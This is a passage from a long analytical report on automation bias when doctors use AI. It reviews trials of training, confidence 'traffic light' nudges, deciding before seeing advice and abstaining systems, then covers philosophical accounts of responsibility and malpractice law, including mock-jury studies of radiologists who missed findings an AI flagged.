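The tendency to take stated confidence at face value seems more likely to carry over to doctors. Their expertise gives them other grounds for doubting an answer, but wrong advice still misled many of the radiologists in the experiments on over-reliance. Medical expertise also doesn't help much with detecting miscalibration, which requires comparing the tool's stated confidence with outcomes over many cases. A hospital can do this more easily than any one doctor because it can pool outcomes from everyone who uses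 the tool.

### Training

One remedy is to teach people when to trust AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians took a 20-hour course before the trial, but it did not eliminate over-reliance. Training may do more to reduce under-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests LLMs help doctors more when the doctors are trained to use AI. Twenty hours is a lot for a busy doctor, but the training adds no time to each patient's care.

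Most such courses teach people about the AI. Another approach is to improve people's judgement of themselves, since someone who overrates their own answer will dismiss good advice and someone who underrates it will accept bad advice. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried three methods: asking people to consider the opposite of their answer, asking them to treat each answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. In a further study with AI advice, calibrating people's self-confidence reduced under-reliance and improved their decisions, but did not reduce over-reliance. Considering the opposite took more mental effort, and people liked it less.

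Working with AI may undo some of this. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* compared people who made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support. Those who worked unaided judged their own performance most accurately. People who left the judgement to the AI became overconfident, while those who also relied on support for memory became underconfident. A doctor who is learning when to overrule an AI may therefore need to keep practising without it.

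### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues followed their first trial with one that tested warnings about each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw a nudge that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and rated each recommendation with a number and a red, orange or green light.

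The rating was the average confidence of three LLMs from different families. According to the trial's registration, these were to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the model that had supplied the advice. A red light meant average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three models were 100% confident.

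Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Under the planned scoring listed on Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, the best final diagnosis earned 18 points and each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earned one, so a higher score mostly reflects better final diagnoses.

This is the best evidence so far that a simple addition to the screen can help doctors using an LLM. But the interval is wide, and the gain could be as small as a point or two. The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases, so they may not come entirely from reduced over-reliance. A red light on a flawed recommendation probably did reduce over-reliance, as intended, but an orange or green light on a sound one may also have persuaded some physicians to accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. Physicians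 got both parts of the nudge or neither, so the trial does not show which part worked.

The rating could itself be wrong in several ways. For example, averaging can hide a disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, and two models are 95% confident in a recommendation while the third is 70% confident. The average is about 87%, so the light is orange, as it would be if all three were 95% confident. The number beside the light would differ, but a doctor in a hurry may look only at the colour.

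A more serious problem is that the three models may share a mistake. The errors in the trial were inserted deliberately, and other models may spot them easily because they would not have made them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 is likely to approve it, and the other two models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. The doctor would then see an orange or green light when a red one was most needed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from AIs, teams that started with a right answer were misled only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

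Sound recommendations can also get a red light, and a doctor who sees many of these false alarms may start to ignore the warnings or reject good advice. Reading a colour takes seconds, so most of the added time goes to extra checking after a red light, which is worthwhile only if red lights usually mark real errors. A trial that used ChatGPT's own mistakes would test this better than one with planted errors.

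### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for example by making them commit to an answer first. Committing first should reduce anchoring. It also leaves a record of what the doctor thought unaided, which may matter in court. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

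Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not eliminate over-reliance. Participants in the photo and puzzle experiments answered first, as did the dermatology physicians who used CORA, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. None of these studies had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first helped.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders, and the physicians who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, about 15% more time per case, and became statistically significant.

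The trial is weak evidence that deciding first doesn't protect physicians from wrong advice. The AI was usually right, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who relied on it heavily usually benefited. The practice is supposed to help when the AI is wrong, which was rare in the trial. Deciding first may even have increased under-reliance, if physicians were reluctant to give up an answer they had already written down.

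The AI's tendency to echo the physicians' answers may also explain some of the disadvantage. A hospital that wants doctors to decide first should therefore have the AI analyse the case without the doctor's answer. The extra minute and a half would be easier to justify for a difficult diagnosis than for a routine prescription.

### Systems that abstain when unsure

An AI can also withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. This should reduce over-reliance without any effort from doctors, because they can't accept wrong advice they never see. Researchers often estimate the benefit by assuming that when the AI abstains, people decide as they would have without it.

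Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians did three cases without AI and saw an AI's score for each condition in the other six. For about half of the clinicians, the system showed the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead.

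On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong scores. Abstention restored some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained failed to give a needed treatment more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely, even though they had all confirmed in advance that an abstention did not mean that. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

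Abstention thus reduced errors of commission but increased errors of omission. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores they hid were right. A real system has to use its own confidence to decide what to hide, so it will show some wrong advice and hide more of the right advice. The tests with altered exam questions suggested that LLMs may be poor at this decision. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also cites a study in which skill at diagnosis did not guarantee skill at abstaining.

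Withholding an AI's advice whenever its confidence is low can also deprive people of help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Assistance based on the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI got right and did not significantly change their accuracy on the other 76. The paper still treats over-reliance as a serious problem on these questions, because participants adopted the AI's wrong answers more than half the time.

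Abstention also affects how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random and the advice was always sound, so any effect came from the abstentions themselves. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. When the AI advised on every decision, their acceptance declined over time. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained.

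All the advice was sound, so the experiment measured under-reliance and could not show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. If the pattern holds in medicine, abstention could make senior doctors more willing to take good advice and save them reading time by withholding the rest. Junior doctors might become less willing to take good advice, and would have to make the hardest decisions without advice.

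## Responsibility: how it moves away from and back to the human

Whatever safeguards a hospital adopts, some doctors will still sign decisions based on wrong AI advice. People often confuse two opposite shifts in responsibility for those decisions. While the system seems to work, a doctor who keeps deferring to it may feel less responsible and stop exercising judgement. If a patient is then harmed, others may blame that same doctor, who had the final say.

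Responsibility can move away from a radiologist and then back to the same person. After months of approving the head CT program's readings, the radiologist may feel that the program is making the decisions. If the program then misses a bleed and the patient dies, the hospital's inquiry starts with the radiologist, who signed the report.

### Felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) examines how people's sense of their own contribution changes as a machine improves. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors for a simulated factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. Each student used two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. For half the students, defective items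 were easier to tell from good ones.

Afterwards the students rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Those with the harder task gave an average rating of 4.3 with the worse system and 2.5 with the better one. For those with the easier task, the averages were 4.9 and 3.9.

Douer and Meyer compared these ratings with a measure of how much the students had actually contributed:

Human contribution = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

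H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's decision before anyone knows the system's output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a program flags half of all scans, and a radiologist agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the scan. Without the program's output, the radiologist's decision has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Knowing the output reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the radiologist's contribution is 47%. If the radiologist always agreed with the program, the contribution would be 0%.

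By this measure, the better system reduced the students' contribution from 77% to 46% on the harder task and from 85% to 60% on the easier one, so they were right to sense that they were contributing less. On the harder task, they still contributed far more than the optimal 12%. They overrated their own ability and would have done better to follow the light every time.

The measure captures influence, not effort or blame. A radiologist who studies every scan and agrees with the program every time scores zero, as does one who never looks. The ratings were also about contribution, but one question asked whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 for the worse system. For the better one, it was 5.0 among students with the easier task and 4.3 among the others. These students could think a human contributed little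 and still, on balance, consider that human responsible.

Doctors also say they remain responsible. Most of the German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice, said clinical decisions were theirs and LLMs were only a support. Yet three of them described cases in which an LLM's answer risked swaying them strongly. Most doctors in *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* agreed that responsibility stays with the doctors and their team, but some worried that future doctors might feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. Doctors' statements that they are responsible are therefore weak evidence that they are exercising judgement.

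Feeling less responsible might also make people less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* calls this worry responsibility diffusion. When several parties share a decision, each may feel less accountable and check less. The experiment by Douer and Meyer does not show this, because relying on the system may have made the students feel less responsible, rather than the other way round. But the students' sense of their contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If doctors are similar, an AI that seems more reliable than it is could make them feel less responsible than they should.

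### Assigned responsibility

After harm occurs, people tend to assign more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) showed this in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using four online experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI, and the story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the human in question was fully responsible.

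When participants judged somebody else, they gave a person working with an AI an average of 64 to 66 points, depending on the experiment, and a person working with a human colleague 51 to 55. When they imagined themselves in the team, they gave themselves 48 to 59 points with an AI partner and 41 to 48 with a human one. In the second experiment, the effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information. A little under half of the effect was statistically linked to participants' belief that the AI had less autonomy than a human would.

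The scale ran only from the person to the AI, so participants could not blame the bank that installed the AI or the company that built it. Holding the person more responsible than the software is hardly unfair, unless it means ignoring the people behind the software. The experiments also used imaginary loans rather than patients, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

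These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Douer and Meyer, because the comparisons were different. Douer and Meyer compared a good machine with a worse one and asked about contribution during routine work, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared a machine with a human colleague and asked about responsibility after an audit had found a mistake.

People assign less responsibility to a human who has less authority. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* randomly assigned 300 participants to read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. Participants rated the human's responsibility at an average of 5.56, 4.44 and 3.87 out of 7, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. This is not surprising, since the scenarios also described how much authority the human had. The result may not apply to doctors,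 whose formal authority stays the same however much of the work the AI does.

A shift in responsibility does not always change the penalty. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. Participants assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers (37.8 versus 35.7), but they did not punish people who followed human advice any less than those who followed AI advice.

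People also distinguish between having to explain a decision and deserving blame for it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) asked participants about bail decisions made with AI. They assigned answerability, which this report calls accountability, more strongly than any other kind of responsibility, to both humans and AI. They assigned blame and liability (having to pay) least strongly.

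In medicine, people mostly hold the doctor responsible. Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted one identifiable person to be accountable, and one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians agreed that they are ultimately responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems work. One physician wanted developers to share responsibility but did not expect them to. According to research cited in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, people consistently see physicians as more liable for harm involving AI than hospitals, AI companies or regulators. Mock jurors also often side against the doctor, as the next section shows.

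### Control and knowledge

Whether the doctor deserves the blame is a separate question. One patient interviewed for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* said that responsibility stays with "the one who is holding the knife in his hands". The patient ties responsibility to control, but philosophers usually require knowledge as well. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) follows Fischer and Ravizza in holding that a person is responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and could freely choose among suitable alternatives (the control condition). Ignorance is no excuse if the person could reasonably have avoided it, so a radiologist who never opened the scan cannot plead ignorance of the bleed.

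Suppose the head CT program reports no bleed on a scan, but it is wrong on 10% of scans like this one. The radiologist glances at the scan, agrees and signs. A slower second look would have shown a faint bleed. By the earlier calculation, a second look is worthwhile whenever the risk of a bleed is above about 4.8%. How much blame the radiologist deserves depends on what the program showed them.

| What the program shows | Knowledge | Control |
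|---|---|---|
| "No bleed, 90% confidence" (calibrated) | The radiologist knows the risk is 10% | They could have looked again, and had reason to |
| "No bleed, 99% confidence" (overconfident) | They believe the risk is 1% | They could have looked again, but saw no reason to |
| "No bleed" (unexplained) | They know that they do not know the risk | They could have looked again, and had reason to |

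With the calibrated program, the radiologist meets both conditions and is to blame for skipping the second look. If the program was overconfident, the radiologist made a reasonable choice based on a false figure, so more of the blame belongs to the developer, who could have tested the figure, and to the hospital, which could have compared it with patients' outcomes. But the radiologist would have a weaker excuse if the hospital had warned them that the program was overconfident.

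An unexplained answer gives the radiologist less information than an overconfident one, but can leave them more to blame. They know they have no basis for trusting it, so they should read the scan as carefully as they would without the program. This reasoning holds only if a human can check the answer. If the program detects patterns that no radiologist can see, the radiologist can choose whether to follow it but has little basis for deciding.

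Control can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program's output. If the hospital has halved the time allowed for each scan because it now has AI, the radiologist may know that the risk is 10% and still not have time to look again. The managers who set the schedule would then deserve much of the blame.

### When nobody is responsible, and when the wrong person is

Matthias argues that for some machines, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Normally, he writes, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. A user who follows the manual is responsible for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. Machines that learn while in use no longer fit this arrangement. In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars learns from video images which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and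 later falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the vehicle relied on what it had learned after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss cancer, but as a result it will tell more healthy people that they have the disease. Matthias argues that an expert cannot be expected to check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places that have no such expert, and nobody would need it if every machine came with one. This argument is weaker now that hospitals routinely use AI alongside specialists. But he also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better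 information than they do, which is still a problem for a doctor who asks an LLM about an unfamiliar field.

The responsibility gap is narrower than it looks when the AI is overconfident. Even if nobody can predict which scan a program will misread, its developer can measure how often it is wrong when it reports 99% confidence. Matthias does not think such statistics settle who is responsible, because they can't rule out an error in a particular case. But he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly disclosing its dangers. A misleading confidence figure hides a danger that the developer could have found by testing.

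*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different problem, in which several people have some control but the blame falls on the person nearest the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. To recover, the pilots needed to lower the nose, but in the confusion they kept raising it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle also became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped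 the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose.

Elish objects that news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which she does not deny, and gave little attention to the rest of the system. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice at flying by hand. Under US certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

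The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it show that no dose had been delivered when one had, so some technicians gave another. The blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it by the time the accidents became public. A missed bleed on a head CT is more like the Air France crash, because the radiologist had the scan to look at and the bleed may seem obvious to anyone who already knows it is there.

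Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her article shows that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. Investigators need to look for others who had control when the wrong person is taking the blame. In a responsibility gap nobody is to blame, but society can still decide who pays, as Matthias notes it does through taxes and insurance. A crumple zone and a gap can occur together, because a gap leaves people looking for someone to blame, and the doctor who signed is the easiest person to find.

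### Do doctors carry a superhuman burden?

Misplaced responsibility may also cause medical errors. Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers made this case in JAMA Health Forum in March 2025. Patil and Myers are management professors, and Lu-Myers is a surgeon. Johns Hopkins Medicine summarises their argument, and Patil explains it further in an interview, Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*. It has four steps:

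1. People see doctors as being in control of the AI tools they use, and hold them responsible for the results.
2. People expect doctors to know when to follow a tool and when to override it.
3. Doctors cannot reliably know this, because the tools do not show how they reach their recommendations.
4. Doctors therefore carry what Myers calls an "almost superhuman" burden, and the strain leads them to rely on AI too much or too little.

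Patil connects this to "superhumanization", the belief that doctors have extraordinary mental, physical and moral abilities, which leads people to hold them to unrealistic standards.

One objection is that doctors should answer for these tools because they choose to use them. Texas McCombs quotes Patil's reply that the doctor "has no control over the systems that the hospital buys". This reply is strong for a program built into the hospital's software, but weaker for an LLM that a doctor decides to consult. A doctor who chooses a tool still can't control its mistakes, but takes on a duty to find out how reliable it is.

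It is also unclear whether AI demands anything new of doctors. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* quotes Myers comparing the situation to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying it. But doctors already base decisions on laboratory tests whose chemistry many of them could not explain, and they answer for those decisions. The difference is that an established test has known error rates, the laboratory is responsible for running it properly, and nobody expects a doctor to sense that one normal-looking result is false.

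Opacity alone is therefore not the problem. The head CT program would be much more like a laboratory test if the hospital measured its errors on local patients, gave radiologists the results and took responsibility for keeping them up to date. This is harder to do for an LLM, which can answer almost any question and may be reliable on one subject and poor on another.

The earlier experiments on over-reliance and miscalibration give good support to the claim that doctors cannot reliably tell when AI is wrong. But doctors do have some ability to tell. The dermatology physicians, for example, resisted CORA's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The burden is superhuman only if people expect doctors to catch nearly every error. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, though jurors may not apply the standard that way.

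The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the burden on doctors leads to errors. Patil says that anxious people who second-guess themselves make worse decisions, but acknowledges that the research behind this is not specific to doctors and that she and her co-authors are "extrapolating to them". The argument is also hard to test because it predicts both over-reliance and under-reliance, so almost any mistake seems to confirm it. A proper test would vary how much blame doctors expect and measure both kinds of error.

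Such a test might even show that blame helps. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, argues that people who feel responsible for a decision examine the information more carefully. It cites an experiment in which participants made better decisions after researchers made them responsible for overall performance. If so, relieving doctors of blame could make them less vigilant and increase over-reliance.

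Blame can improve checking only if the person can find the error. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had a drug reference that would have exposed every faulty alert, so a stronger sense of responsibility might have helped them. It would do little for a radiologist who has no time for a second look, or for a doctor who can't check an LLM's answer. More blame would probably just make them more anxious, as Patil and her co-authors fear. A sensible policy would hold doctors responsible for skipping checks they could have made, but not for missing errors that no reasonable check would have caught.

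Holding others responsible does not have to reduce the doctor's responsibility. On the scale used by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants could give one party more responsibility only by giving the other less, but moral blame does not have to add up to 100%. Suppose a hospital ignores reports that its program misses faint bleeds, and a radiologist signs a report without looking at the scan. Either could have prevented the harm, and the failings of one do not excuse the other. Gitau asks whether responsibility lies with the clinician who accepted the advice without enough scrutiny, the developer who released an overconfident model or the institution that lacked safeguards, and it may lie with all three. Compensation is different because a patient's losses are a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe.

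This suggests that blaming hospitals as well would not be enough alone to relieve doctors. A radiologist who must still catch every error gains little from knowing that the hospital is also at fault, but making the task easier would help.

### What hospitals could do

Much of what Patil and her co-authors propose is meant to do that. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, they want hospitals to give doctors checklists and guidelines for evaluating AI advice, and to track patients' outcomes to find out where the AI helps. Doctors would receive the results, and teams that include administrators, data scientists, engineers and lawyers would help to refine them. Doctors would also practise with AI in simulations, where mistakes cannot hurt a patient. Medical Economics reports that they also want clearer laws on who is responsible, as does the American Medical Association, whose proposals are covered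 in the section on shared liability.

Tracking outcomes is the most promising of these ideas because it directly addresses the knowledge condition, and a hospital has far more cases to learn from than any one doctor. Patil says administrators do not currently get this feedback from clinicians. The case for training is weaker, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial still did worse when given flawed advice, despite a 20-hour course. Simulations may work better if they include realistic AI errors and doctors learn immediately which ones they missed. Checklists take time, so a hospital that adds one without reducing the workload could add to the burden.

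Hospitals may have a reason to avoid collecting outcome data. A hospital that has never measured a program's errors can say it did not know about them, although that is a poor excuse if it could easily have found out. Once it has the figures, it meets the knowledge condition as well as the control condition, so if it keeps a bad program running, it will be hard to put all the blame on the radiologist.

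## Negligence: how juries and courts judge the doctor who used AI

A radiologist can deserve blame for a missed bleed and still owe the patient nothing, because a court awards damages only when the patient proves a legal claim. The usual claim is malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. As Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain, the United States and Germany require much the same proof, and the patient generally has to provide it. Applied to the head CT, it has four elements:

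1. Duty: the radiologist owed the patient care. Nobody is likely to dispute this about a radiologist who signed the report.
2. Breach: the radiologist fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the circumstances.
3. Causation: a correct report would have prevented at least some of the harm. If the patient would have died anyway, the claim fails.
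4. Damage: the patient suffered an injury or loss.

AI usually matters most to the question of breach. Competent radiologists miss some bleeds, so a wrong report does not prove negligence, and the AI's reading may affect whether the mistake seems excusable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opaque AI also makes causation harder to establish. This is mainly a problem for patients who sue the developer, because they have to show that a software fault led to the injury. A patient who sues the radiologist doesn't need to explain why the program made a mistake.

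In the United States, lay juries hear experts hired by each side and choose between them, while German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the doctor breached the standard of care.

### Which of the four outcomes can lead to a suit

| What the radiologist does | Report | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice | Wrong | Would a competent radiologist have caught the AI's mistake? |
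| Overrules right advice | Wrong | Did the radiologist have a good reason to reject the advice? |
| Follows right advice | Correct | Normally nothing, because there is no error to sue over |
| Overrules wrong advice | Correct | Normally nothing, for the same reason |

If a patient's only possible complaint is that the report was wrong, the patient has a case only if the radiologist followed wrong advice or overruled correct advice. A radiologist who signs a correct AI reading without looking at the scan has been careless but has hurt nobody, so the patient has no damage to sue for. Negligence law therefore does little to discourage automation bias until the AI makes a mistake.

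Treatment is less clear-cut than diagnosis. A patient can have a severe reaction to the right drug and sue the doctor who followed sound advice to prescribe it. A doctor can also reject a bad recommendation and choose an equally bad treatment. In both cases the court would ask whether the decision was reasonable when the doctor made it.

Jurors see an unrepresentative sample of a doctor's disagreements with AI. Out of 1,000 patients, the head CT program described earlier flags 18 who have a bleed and 49 who do not. Suppose a radiologist correctly overrules all 49 false flags and wrongly overrules two of the true ones. The radiologist was right in 49 of 51 disagreements, but only the two patients whose bleeds were missed have any reason to sue. The jury will hear only that the software found a bleed and the doctor said there wasn't one.

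### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied how 1,334 US adults judge such cases, and published the study in NEJM AI in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results. Of the participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed lung cancer in a patient who died.

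Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. One version had no AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, it had found it. One version in each pair also gave the AI's error rate. When the AI had found nothing, this was a false omission rate of 1% (the share of negative findings that are wrong). When it had flagged the abnormality, this was a false discovery rate of 50% (the share of positive findings that are wrong). Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff (the patient or family bringing the suit).

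| Version of the story | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate stated | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% false discovery rate stated | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The defence fared worse when an AI had found the abnormality than when no AI was used, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that had also missed the abnormality made no clear difference.

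It can be reasonable to judge a radiologist more harshly for reporting nothing after an AI flag, because the radiologist was told where to look and ignored a warning that one working without AI never had. Jurors may also take the flag as evidence that the abnormality was visible. But how much a flag should count depends on how often the program's flags are right, and without an error rate people have to guess. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that many guess too high because they tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

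Stating the error rate removed the whole penalty in the bleed case. It helped less in the cancer case, and with only about 136 people per version, neither improvement there was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that people may have reacted to differences between the diseases and in how severe the outcomes were. A defence lawyer therefore can't count on error rates to persuade a jury.

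It is also unclear why mentioning error rates helped the doctor. The researchers suggest that people are more forgiving of a doctor's mistakes when they hear that the AI makes mistakes too. That could explain both results for the bleed. But a 1% false omission rate also makes the AI sound very good, so people may have thought that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare a low error rate with a high one.

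The 50% false discovery rate is a weaker defence than participants seem to have thought. A radiologist who knows that half of the flags are right has a very good reason to look again, since by the earlier calculation a risk of only about 4.8% is enough to justify a second look. Disagreeing with the program can be reasonable at that false discovery rate, but the rate isn't evidence that this radiologist took enough care before disagreeing.

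Lawyers can also choose which error rate to present. A plaintiff's lawyer could tell the jury that the head CT program is 95% specific, which jurors may misread just as doctors do, and the defence could reply that 73% of its flags at this hospital are wrong. Both figures are accurate, but only the second describes how far the radiologist should have trusted a flag. Even careful explanations of error rates can mislead. Brown University's account of the study defines the false omission rate as "the proportion of AI results that AI incorrectly flagged as negative", which sounds like a share of all results rather than of negative ones. Those two shares are almost the same for the head CT program, but the same mistake with the false discovery rate would give 5% instead of 73%.

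### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a second study in Nature Health, which tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects how people judge a mistake. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults read about a 50-year-old who came to the emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

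In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study when there was no AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side with the plaintiff after a single read, but the increase calculated from these figures is about 41%.

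Negligence depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care, so jurors are right to consider how the radiologist reached the answer. Still, the second reading did nothing for the patient, and one could argue that missing the same bleed twice is worse than missing it once. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that people may reward a double read as deliberate, while a single read may look like passive deference to the AI. The point about deference doesn't fit, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. A simpler explanation is that a radiologist who looks twice seems to have tried harder.

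The study varied both the number of readings and whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result, so it can't show which mattered to participants. A radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result might have received just as much sympathy. This is worth knowing because in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored lower than those who saw it first. If hospitals adopt double reading only because jurors like it, they may get better legal protection without better diagnoses. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

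Double reading also creates evidence. If the first reading says "no bleed" and the second confirms it after the AI flags one, the record shows that the doctor reconsidered. But if the first reading correctly reports a bleed and the doctor drops it because the AI found nothing, the record shows that the doctor had the right answer and gave it up. The AI's findings may also be on file. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store them permanently with the images. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* predicts that malpractice cases will examine whether the clinician considered the AI's input, whether they overrode it and why. A doctor who wrote down a specific reason at the time, such as an artefact in the flagged area, will be better able to explain the decision than one who has to remember it years later.

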